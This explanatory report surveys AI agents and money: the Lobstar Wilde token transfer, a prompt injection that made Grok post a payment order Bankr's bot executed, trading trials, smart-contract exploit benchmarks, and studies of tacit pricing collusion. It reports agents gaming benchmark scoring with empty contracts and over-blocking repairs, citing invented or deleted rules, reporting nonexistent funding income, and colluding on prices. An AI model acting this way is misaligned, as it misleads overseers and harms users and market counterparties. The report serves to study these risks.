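Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model run continuously and use tools. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash writes that the agent had a wallet with $50,000, an X account and permission to trade. Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR for people who begged on X and sending it to them with a mocking post.

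On February 22, 2026, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL (Solana's currency, worth about $320 in total) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent had recently restarted after a crash. A tool name in its conversation had exceeded a 200-character limit, so the model's provider rejected every further request. Pash had then opened a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

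OpenClaw stores long-term notes in files. Before it shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important there. The crash bypassed this step, and the agent had never written down that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR. It picked up the habit of giving tokens away from reading the old conversations, but not the size of its holding. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent all of it.

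Lost memory is only part of the explanation. The agent could read its balance on the public ledger at any time, and it did so correctly, but it had no record of the balance before the purchase. Checking the balance before and after, or reading the amount from the purchase itself, would have given the right number of tokens bought without any memory. Even at $0.0038 per token, the lowest price reported, $300 would have bought fewer than 80,000 tokens.

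*"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) reports both Pash's account and a rival one, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent 52,439,283. Such slips are easy to make because blockchains record token amounts as whole numbers of tiny units. But a slip by a factor of 1,000 would have matched the wallet's entire balance only by coincidence, and the 52,439 figure may just be the amount sent divided by 1,000. Pash's explanation is more likely because it accounts for the agent sending everything, though it comes from the person responsible for the agent.

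Some users suspected a publicity stunt, according to HODL FM, but nothing has confirmed this. The attention increased trading, and the fees went to the agent's wallet, which Pash says held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. That was a motive for a stunt, but an accident would have had the same result.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, says the agent misinterpreted the request. If Pash is right, the agent understood the request well enough but got the amount wrong, so understanding the request better would not have prevented the transfer.

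### What the gift was worth

In a post quoted by ForkLog, the agent put its loss at a quarter of a million dollars. Chloe gives $440,000, the OECD entry $441,000 and Pash about $450,000. These figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price that was changing quickly. HODL FM reports prices of $0.0038 and later $0.011, which would make the tokens worth about $199,000 and $577,000 respectively.

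The recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens because, as with Mango's token, nobody could sell so large a holding at the quoted price. The $450,000 figure is a poor measure of what Pash lost, both for that reason and because strangers had given the agent nearly all of the tokens.

### A chatbot's post as a payment order

Bankr, a crypto trading service, lets people instruct its bot by posting on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, which replies publicly to users on X, got a wallet this way.

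*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) traces the money in Grok's wallet to trading fees from a token called DebtReliefBot (DRB). On March 7, 2025, a user asked Grok to name a token and launched its suggestion through Bankr. Later that day, another user manipulated Grok into giving up about 4 ETH of the fees, and Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok. The wallet collected more than $600,000 in further fees within a week.

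The safeguard was no longer in place on May 4, 2026, when an attacker got Grok to post text that amounted to a payment order and Bankr's bot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at nearly $174,000, within the $150,000 to $200,000 range given in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr's founder said a full rewrite of the bot had dropped the block on Grok's posts. Bankr has since added a stricter block.

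The attacker did not need the wallet's private key, because Bankr's bot acted on posts from the account that owned the wallet, and Grok turned the attacker's text into such a post. The mistake was to treat anything the account posted as its owner's decision. That is reasonable for a person's account, but a chatbot that answers everyone lets strangers influence what its account posts. Security researchers call a program in the bot's position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority. Training Grok to reject suspicious requests might have stopped this attempt, whereas a spending limit or a list of approved recipients would have applied regardless of what Grok wrote.

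Losing the earlier safeguard was the most avoidable part, because Bankr had already solved the problem once. A routine test could have posted a payment order from Grok's account and checked that no money moved. That test would have failed as soon as the rewrite removed the block.

Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds had been returned, leaving roughly $35,000 in dispute. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, some reports described the retained tokens as an informal reward for finding a bug. The DRB Task Force called it theft and said the attacker had offered the 80% only after DRB's community obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, most of the money came back because the attacker had failed to stay anonymous.

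### How autonomous the agents are

Two incidents cannot show what AI agents usually do with money. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI. They classified 1,035 as DeFi trading or investment agents and chose ten for closer study, favoring the largest of each type.

Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money, and one of those was Alpha Arena, a trading contest for language models. Two others placed funds in passive strategies, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades. The blockchain shows that a wallet signed a transaction, but not whether a program or a person decided on it, and Yu and colleagues could not verify autonomy at any of the four projects with public wallet addresses. The ten are not a random sample, so the three-in-ten share may not hold for all 1,035.

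The team behind ElizaOS, a popular framework for building such agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. By September 2025, people had launched more than 17,000 agents on a second platform, Virtuals Protocol, but its team said most were basic connections to outside services and few could carry out advanced trades. Both teams had an incentive to make their products sound more capable, so their statements are fairly good evidence of how limited the agents were in 2025.

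### Who made money

Many of these projects sell a token of their own. Buyers are betting that the token will rise, and they have no dependable claim on what the agent earns. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the agents' treasuries and the token holders separately, using the same formula:

profit = (sale proceeds − cost of tokens sold) + (value of tokens still held − their cost)

Suppose a holder buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $4. The method counts the oldest tokens as sold first, so the sale makes a $300 profit. If the price then falls by 93% to $0.28, the remaining tokens, which cost $300, are worth $28, a loss of $272. The total profit is therefore $28.

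The study applied this to 11 treasuries on Solana and 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens.

| | Result at the latest count |
|---|---|
| Combined profit of the treasuries | $34.3 million |
| Combined loss of token holders | $191.7 million |
| Wallets in profit | 259,016 (28%) |
| Wallets with a loss | 575,246 (62%) |
| Gains of the most profitable 1% of winning wallets | $1.81 billion (81.4% of all gains) |

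These figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, so most of the money moved from some holders to others. The median holder of the largest token, ai16z (later renamed ElizaOS), was down only $3.93, and no project's median loss reached $30.

The treasuries' profit is weak evidence of trading skill because the method counts every rise in a balance as a purchase and every fall as a sale at that day's price, even if the change was a gift or transfer. The Eliza agent's treasury held $23 million at its peak but only $138,957 on November 30, 2025. Most of the large gain the study reports for it probably comes from tokens that left the wallet, whether or not the agent sold them.

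The holders' losses are an even worse measure of how well the agents traded. The tokens fell 93% on average from their peaks, while SOL's worst fall in the same period was 54%. A token's price could also have almost nothing to do with how much money the agent had. Axelrod, one of the three active traders, never had more than $2,244 in its treasury, though its token reached a total value of $22.7 million.

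### Trials with real money

Trading trials test language models more directly, because each model starts with a known sum. In Alpha Arena's first season, four of six models lost money trading crypto. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 down to GPT-5's $4,126, a 59% loss. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. The organizers then held four contests in US technology stocks (Bloomberg, via ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

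In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on real events. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest trial, DX Terminal Pro, in which users funded 3,505 vaults with ETH and a language model traded with the money in each.

| Trial | Accounts | Market and length | Result |
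|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (2025) | 6 models, $10,000 each | Crypto, just over two weeks | 2 of 6 in profit; returns from +22% to −59% |
| Alpha Arena, stock contests | 8 models in 4 contests, $10,000 each time | US technology stocks, two weeks | 6 of 32 in profit; about a third of the money lost |
| Prediction Arena (2026) | 6 models, $10,000 each | Kalshi, 57 days | None in profit; returns from −16.0% to −30.8% |
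| DX Terminal Pro (2026) | 3,505 vaults | 12 small tokens, 21 days | 16.2% in profit; the median vault kept 49% of its value |

Prediction Arena also reports drawdowns (the largest fall from an account's peak) of 16.3% to 30.9%. For four of the six models, the drawdown was almost the same as the final loss, so those accounts never rose much above $10,000. Grok 4.20, by contrast, was up 15.5% on February 6 and finished down 20%. The 18.4% drawdown reported for GPT-5.2 must be wrong, because it is smaller than the model's 20.5% loss.

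The same models lost only 1.1% on average during four weeks on Polymarket, another betting exchange, where they could choose their own markets. They may have chosen well, but they also traded much less. They made 481 trades, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi in twice the time, and one model made none.

Fees explain part of the poor result in DX Terminal Pro. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling a token cost about 4.5%. Fifteen round trips with a whole vault would have halved its value even if prices had never moved, and a human trading as often would have paid the same. Users withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited, so total losses were milder than the median suggests. Larger vaults presumably did better or had more of their ETH left untraded.

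Results on live prices without confirmed real money were more mixed. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded currencies for six weeks from April 2026, with returns from +9.9% to −15.1%. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 34.5% from March to August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account was simulated, its drawdown was larger than the fund's, and fixed rules could stand in for the language models, so the gain is weak evidence of the models' own judgment.

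Most of these trials were too short to separate skill from luck, and the models have since been replaced by stronger ones. But stronger models may not trade better. In June 2026 Barton and colleagues gave three models, including Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5, the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90–95% for two Qwen models, but it cost about 25 times as much. A replay cannot show how a model would do in a live market, but this is decent evidence that general ability does not automatically turn into trading profit.

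### Invented rules and deleted instructions

DX Terminal Pro's developers recorded each agent's instructions, reasoning and trades, and these records show how some bad decisions came about. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests before the launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The developers cut the share to 3% by removing wording that sounded like law and telling the model that its past decisions were not precedents.

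Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the developers moved the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

The agents also misread what a token would pay. The contest periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. In one test, a token's price crashed before its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have paid more. Their instructions had described the crash before the compensation. Putting the compensation first helped raise the share of ETH that agents invested from 42.9% to 78.0%.

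In June 2026, the same laboratory began running a second group of agents, which traded perpetuals mostly with simulated money. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its instructions, and cited the deleted text three weeks later. Other agents reported income from funding payments on a platform that paid none.

The second group also handled risk badly. Median leverage was 5 times in both calm and volatile markets. Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. The developers tried making the model calculate how close a position was to liquidation before opening it. Positions for which it stated that distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance mainly when they were about to take a large risk, so the calculation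 probably did not cause the extra liquidations, but it did not prevent them.

Automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved on the agents' own decisions by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, though the group would still not have been profitable. The laboratory builds the software around trading models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that this software matters more than the model. However, it also published heavy losses, which makes its measurements more believable.

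### Correct data, wrong conclusion

The bots that liquidated healthy loans on Moonwell and Aave worked as their operators had intended but were given a wrong price. In the AI incidents, the data were mostly correct, but the programs misinterpreted them.

| Program | What it had to go on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moonwell's liquidation bots | A price of $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200 | The price was false |
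| Lobstar Wilde | Its true balance | It took the whole balance for its latest purchase |
| Bankr's bot | A genuine post from Grok's account | It took the post for the owner's order |
| DX Terminal Pro's test agents | A true price and a true compensation rule | They gave the falling price too much weight |

A check on incoming prices would have helped only at Moonwell. Lobstar Wilde and Bankr would have needed a check on outgoing payments, because transferring a wallet's entire holding to a stranger is suspicious whatever reasoning led to it.

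Rule-driven bots can also lose track of their own state, as the MakerDAO keeper with the missing transaction did in March 2020. But that error followed from the code, so a developer could reproduce and fix it. Lobstar Wilde had given away tokens many times without trouble, and a test of those giveaways would probably have passed. The failure required a crash, a restart and a balance check at the wrong moment.

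Language models also make it harder to withdraw an instruction. An ordinary bot stops using a setting when its operator deletes it, but an AI agent may find the old instruction in its notes or past conversations and keep following it, as the agent with the deleted strategy did for weeks.

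## Tests of AI agents that exploit contracts and instructions

Lobstar Wilde and most of the trading models lost money through bad decisions. A capable AI agent could also do harm by finding a flaw in a protocol and taking other people's deposits. Researchers have mostly tested this by instructing agents to attack private copies of real smart contracts, and the best agents now often succeed. There is much less evidence on whether an agent would exploit a flaw without being told to while pursuing an ordinary goal such as profit. The clearest examples of agents doing so come from tests in which they gamed the scoring.

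### Contracts that attackers had already robbed

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test they built with Anthropic's support. It uses 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got a copy of the blockchain at a past date, the contract's code, 60 minutes and a million coins of the blockchain's currency. It passed if it ended with at least 0.1 coins more than it started with. Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. At least one model succeeded on 207 of them (51%), and the simulated thefts came to $550.1 million.

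The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the study also tested them on contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 most recent. Agents a year earlier had exploited 2%.

The dollar totals are a less reliable measure than the success rates, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The amount taken depends mainly on how much money a contract holds, and the study found no meaningful link between that amount and the complexity of the code. The agent's skill still affects the amount. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for the same weakness elsewhere.

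*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded in all 12 cases and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The sample is small, and Anthropic was testing its own models. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also found a big jump in the model's ability to exploit weaknesses in code generally, so the improvement is probably real.

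### A scan that made $218

Every contract in SCONE-bench has a flaw worth exploiting. An attacker looking for new victims also has to pay for many searches that find nothing, so Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. Four days after the agents found one of these flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

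That profit would hardly pay for setting up the scan, but costs were falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by 70%. A similar cut in the cost of the scan would have raised the profit to about $2,650. The contracts were also small targets, since a contract needed only $1,000 of tradable funds to be included in the study. Large protocols hold far more money, but their code has usually had more scrutiny.

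Attackers have an advantage when agents scan contracts for flaws because they can test each possible exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and discard whatever fails. A false alarm costs them a dollar or two. A defender who asks an agent for a list of possible flaws may need an expert to check every entry.

### Why another test found no successful exploits

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests agents on contract flaws that human auditors reported, mostly in public competitions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it contains 117 flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit test, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 six months earlier. That test covers only some of the flaws, 24 of 120 at launch, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

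The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four vulnerabilities EVMbench rated as severe could not be exploited. One supposed attack relied on arithmetic that newer versions of the programming language reject. OpenZeppelin also pointed out that the models had probably seen many of the benchmark's audit reports in training. The firm sells human audits, but anyone can check its objections against the code.

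*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the exploit tasks and got lower scores, at most 49.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 61.1% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested had already been released. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that they could grade. But five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours per contract, and all 110 attempts failed.

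Weak models cannot explain this result, because the older Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. But SCONE-bench gave agents a million coins, up to eight attempts and a summary of the contract's balances and settings, while Peng, Wu and Zhou made agents gather that information and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. The 22 thefts may also have been harder. The absence of any successes is therefore good evidence that success depends on how much help an agent gets, but weak evidence that AI could not have carried out these attacks, because a real attacker can supply such help and flash loans can replace much of the starting money.

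### Finding and repairing flaws

Two later benchmarks test attack and defence on the same collection of past cases. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real thefts. The strongest attacker, GPT-5.5, took a simulated $57.4 million across 200 of them, at a cost of $2.39 per case. It captured an average of 43.7% of the original thief's profit per case. The test made this easier by naming the type of flaw and the faulty function.

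In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered contracts from 203 public cases so that the original attack no longer worked but a modified one did. Their benchmark, ReCast, lets agents search the internet. They tested six models, which did not include the leading ones from Anthropic or OpenAI, on a sample of 61 cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best at all three tasks, at an average cost of 3 cents per search for a flaw, 21 cents per exploit attempt and 22 cents per repair.

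The table gives the best agent score on each task, using launch figures for EVMbench. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported EVMbench's defence scores.

| Test | Exploiting the flaw | Finding it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench (February 2026) | 72.2% | 45.6% | 41.5% |
| Retest on 22 new thefts (March 2026) | 0% | 65.0% | not tested |
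| CyberChainBench (June 2026) | 43.7% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| ReCast (October 2026) | 65.2% | 46.6% | 62.3% |

Attack looks easier than defence in three of the four rows, but the tasks are not equally hard. In EVMbench, an agent looking for flaws must find every known flaw in a large body of code, while the exploit tasks are a small selection. Defence scores may also overstate the agents' ability when the cases are old. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the flaws behind thefts before 2025 but only 20.9% of those from 2025 onwards. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%, perhaps because memory helps more with naming a flaw than with writing a working attack.

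The benchmarks give different results for repairs. Peng, Wu and Zhou note that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of EVMbench's flaws once it knew which mechanism was broken, which suggests that finding the flaw is the hard part. On CyberChainBench, however, the best agent repaired only 23.4%, even though agents were given the faulty function and a record of the attack. A repair counted only if past legitimate transactions still worked on the new code. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1.1% of cases. On a lending protocol, a repair like that could stop a thief by blocking borrowers and lenders too.

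### Agents that gamed the scoring

While developing CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues saw agents exploit the scoring without being told to. An early version gave 0.3 points out of 1 for any attack program that compiled, so agents submitted empty contracts and collected the points. An early version of the repair task checked only that the attack failed, so agents made the faulty function reject every call, including legitimate ones.

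Huang and colleagues fixed both problems by awarding points only for attack programs that made a profit and repairs that left legitimate transactions working. They do not report how often agents had gamed the earlier rules. Because they changed the scoring but not the instructions, we cannot tell whether asking agents to respect the purpose of the task would have been enough.

It's also hard to tell whether an agent is gaming the scoring or failing at the task. Gemini submitted its useless repairs after the fix, when they earned nothing, so it may have been unable to write better ones. An agent that has run out of ideas might likewise submit an empty contract. The empty contracts are therefore stronger evidence of a bad scoring rule than of a motive to cheat. Someone who pays an agent by results loses the same amount whether it cheated or failed.

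ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, provides rates for a related behavior in ordinary software. An agent receives details of one flaw and must use it to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. Mythos Preview retrieved the code 226 times, but used a different flaw in 69 of those cases (31%). Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of 36 cases (58%). The graders gave no credit for these break-ins. The results are weak evidence of dishonesty, since any working flaw led to the code, but they show how often an agent can reach a goal by a route its testers did not plan.

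Agents in ReCast took a different shortcut and copied published answers from the internet. They solved 23.2% of the unaltered tasks this way, and 13.9% of the altered tasks, where an old attack no longer worked as written. Copying also worked on some altered tasks partly because an old diagnosis or repair often still applied. The researchers had deliberately left internet access open, so copying was not a breach of trust.

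In all these tests, somebody had asked for an attack or a repair. A trading agent that manipulated a market without being asked would be more worrying, but the evidence for that is weaker. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, warn that financial agents can learn to manipulate markets or fix prices. Their example is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it intends to cancel. The paper is mainly a proposal for supervising such agents, so it shows that specialists take the risk seriously more than it shows how common the behavior is.

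When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity tests.

The scoring problems still matter for anyone who tells an agent to maximize profit, because the account balance then becomes the agent's score. A program that ranked plans by expected profit alone would have rated Eisenberg's trades on Mango Markets very highly. Telling the agent to make money within the law would not settle whether it may make such trades, because judges and prosecutors have long argued over their legality.

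### Which liquidation failures an agent could have found

The benchmarks mostly contain flaws that an attacker can exploit in one transaction, using code and prices on a single blockchain. Some liquidation failures fit that description much better than others.

| Failure | What an agent would have had to notice | How well the tests cover this |
|---|---|---|
| Moonwell, November 2025 | A token priced far above its real value | Well, apart from the need for speed |
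| Moonwell, February 2026 | A missing multiplication in public code | Well |
| Aave, March 2026 | Two settings that did not fit together after an update | Partly, because some of the code was private |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | Profit that one account owed to another with the same owner | Poorly, because it took many trades on several exchanges |
| Hyperliquid, March 2025 | A vault that had to take over an oversized position | Poorly, for the same reason |
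| MakerDAO, March 2020 | Auctions with no minimum bid and no rivals | Hardly at all, because it depended on congestion and timing |

Moonwell's missing multiplication is the best example of how agents could help in defence, because an agent could have checked the public code before the upgrade took effect. GitHub's Copilot had already missed the error, so one check would not have been enough. If each check had a 40% chance of catching a flaw and the checks were independent, five would catch it 92% of the time. But similar models tend to miss the same flaws. In the retest on 22 new thefts, all eight agents missed the flaw in four cases.

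After Moonwell's earlier error, the borrower acted within about 30 seconds, which left no time for an agent to study the protocol. The benchmarks, by contrast, freeze the blockchain and give agents 30 minutes or more. At $1.22 a run, an hourly scan would cost about $29 a day and would almost always come too late. An attacker would do better to have an AI agent write a rule-driven bot in advance and leave it to wait for an absurd price.

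Simulating an attack on MakerDAO's auctions could give the wrong result, because a private copy of the blockchain has no rival keepers. A bid of one wei would win in the simulation on any day, but in the real auctions other keepers would have outbid it on most days. OpenAI's EVMbench excludes behavior that depends on precise timing, and Huang and colleagues list governance manipulation and delayed oracle prices among the attacks their benchmark lacks.

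Simulations also leave out people who change the outcome afterwards. A program that modeled only Hyperliquid's published rules would have predicted a large gain on JELLY, but the validators overrode those rules. Simulations omit attacks on the systems around a contract as well. SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that rely on stolen keys or deceiving people, and testing only Aave's contracts would not have revealed the compromised computers behind the forged rsETH message.

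Agents might be more useful for testing the limits on automated updates. An agent could carry out the review that LlamaRisk proposed after Aave's March 2026 error by searching for permitted settings that would expose healthy loans to liquidation. A simulation could then confirm each one. The search would require only the public contracts and current prices, and would not depend on rival bidders or the agent's speed.

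## Experiments with many AI agents: collusion, runs and synchronized selling

Benchmarks such as SCONE-bench test one agent at a time, but liquidation depends on many programs that react to each other. A group can do damage even if each member acts sensibly. In simulations, AI agents have kept prices above the competitive level, brought down a solvent bank and sold shares at the same time, mostly without being told to cooperate or cause harm.

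### Four causes of the same low price

Suppose ten lots of collateral in a row sell for 70% of the market price. At least four causes would produce the same winning bids, so the bids alone are not enough to identify the cause.

| Cause | Why nobody bids more | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The bidders have promised not to outbid each other | Messages or payments between them |
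| Learned tacit collusion | Each bidder has learned that a higher bid leads to costly competition later | If one bidder is made to bid more, the others retaliate for a while |
| Identical responses | Similar programs make the same cautious estimate | Nobody retaliates, and a different program bids more |
| Lack of competitors | The winner has no active rival | One more independent bidder raises the price at once |

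A lack of competing bidders was enough to produce MakerDAO's near-zero auction prices in March 2020, so a ban on messages between bots would have changed nothing. Recruiting more keepers would do little against collusion if the new keepers also joined the agreement.

Researchers can test for retaliation by forcing one program to change its price. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports such a test on a program that had learned to charge high prices. The program cut its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's increase, as expected from tacit collusion. A regulator can't easily run this test in a live market because nobody can replay the same day with one price changed.

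### How trading programs learn to hold back

Traders with private information make more money together if each trades less. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $110, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 units, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes $11.10. If each buys only 2.5 units, the price rises to $105 and each makes $12.50. This restraint costs other people money, and the price reflects less of what the two traders know.

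The arrangement is unstable because either trader could make $14.10 by buying 3.75 units while the other held back. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, investigated whether simple learning programs would hold back anyway. Their simulated market contains informed traders, traders who place random orders, investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets the price. The informed traders use Q-learning, in which a program estimates what each action earns and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

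The trading programs earned profits above the competitive level in two ways. When random orders were small and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to punish one another for trading too much. If the price moved further than it would if they were all holding back, they all traded aggressively for a time, which lowered everyone's profit. A program that bought too much gained once and then lost in later rounds.

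Punishment does not work when random orders are large, because they hide who bought too much. The programs still trade cautiously, but now because they all make the same mistake. Suppose a bold strategy earns $10 a round on average, with results anywhere between −$20 and $40, while a cautious one always earns $8. A program that moves its estimate halfway towards each new result will lower its estimate for the bold strategy from $10 to −$5 after a single $20 loss. It then switches to the cautious strategy and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky round does less harm, because the program keeps using the bold strategy and later results bring the estimate back down.

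The program's choice of strategy therefore depends heavily on how quickly it forgets old results. If it moved its estimate only 5% of the way toward the new result, the same bad round would lower the estimate from $10 to $8.50, and the program would keep using the bold strategy. Dou and colleagues found that faster forgetting raised the programs' joint profits in markets of this kind.

Fewer random orders make punishment more reliable, but they also make unlucky rounds rarer and so reduce the shared mistake. A regulator who reduced random orders could therefore strengthen the collusion that relies on punishment while weakening the collusion that comes from the shared mistake.

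All the simulated traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say using the same algorithm helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and argue that traders would avoid better algorithms because an upgrade would start a race that destroyed everyone's profits. This last argument is the least convincing part of the paper, since a trading firm that upgrades can earn a lot before its rivals catch up. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey, makes the more persuasive point that a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but may not if they all make the same error.

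Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while according to the Wharton paper there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters for assigning blame, and "collusion" is an odd word for a shared learning error, but other traders get the same bad prices whatever the behavior is called.

### Language models that set prices

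Q-learning programs need long training, and rivals can exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them to set prices. Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote plans for the next round. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not say that the competitor was a computer.

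Each product costs $1 to make, and sales depend on both prices:

units sold by firm A = 100 × a ÷ (a + b + 1)

Here a is e raised to the power (2 − A's price) ÷ 0.25, and b is the same expression with B's price. The 1 represents customers who buy neither product. If the firms compete, both charge about $1.47 and earn $22.29 a round. A single owner of both would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 a round from each.

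Under this formula, punishment can sustain the higher price. When both firms charge $1.92, one firm does best in the short run by cutting its price to $1.66, which raises its profit to about $41. If the rival then returns to competitive pricing for good, the firm that cut its price gains about $7 once but loses more than $11 in every later round.

Both versions of the instructions told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability (the "profit prompt"), and the other reminded it that a lower price usually sells more (the "undercutting prompt"). Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher prices and nearly the maximum total profit. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds of other pairings, in which both firms used the same model and prompt. The last column is the share of the gap between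 competitive and monopoly profit that the agents captured.

| | Price | Profit per firm | Share of possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | $22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | $28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers earlier profits | $1.69 | $28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | $1.79 | $27.19 | 43% |
| One owner of both firms | $1.92 | $33.75 | 100% |

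Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits hardly changed its prices, although an agent that cares less about future profits should have less reason to fear retaliation. The agents also wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future may have drawn the agents' attention to it. An operator would find it hard to predict such effects by reading the prompt.

The problem persisted with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in runs from February 2026. With the undercutting prompt, the GPT-5.2 agents charged a higher average price than the GPT-4 agents but earned a lower average profit. This suggests they often charged unequal prices or went above the monopoly price, so the newer model was not simply better at colluding. A follow-up by some of the same researchers found that Claude and Gemini models also priced above the competitive level, to varying degrees.

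To find out why the GPT-4 agents avoided low prices, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were about avoiding one. When the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a substantially higher price. A sentence about undercutting made it set a lower one. This is strong evidence that the written plans affected prices and did not merely justify them afterwards. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, so worry about them can hardly be the whole explanation.

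The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cut with lower prices of their own for several rounds, which is consistent with punishment. When one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent earned more than its rival. Owners who noticed this would have a reason to switch to the undercutting prompt, which could bring prices down over time.

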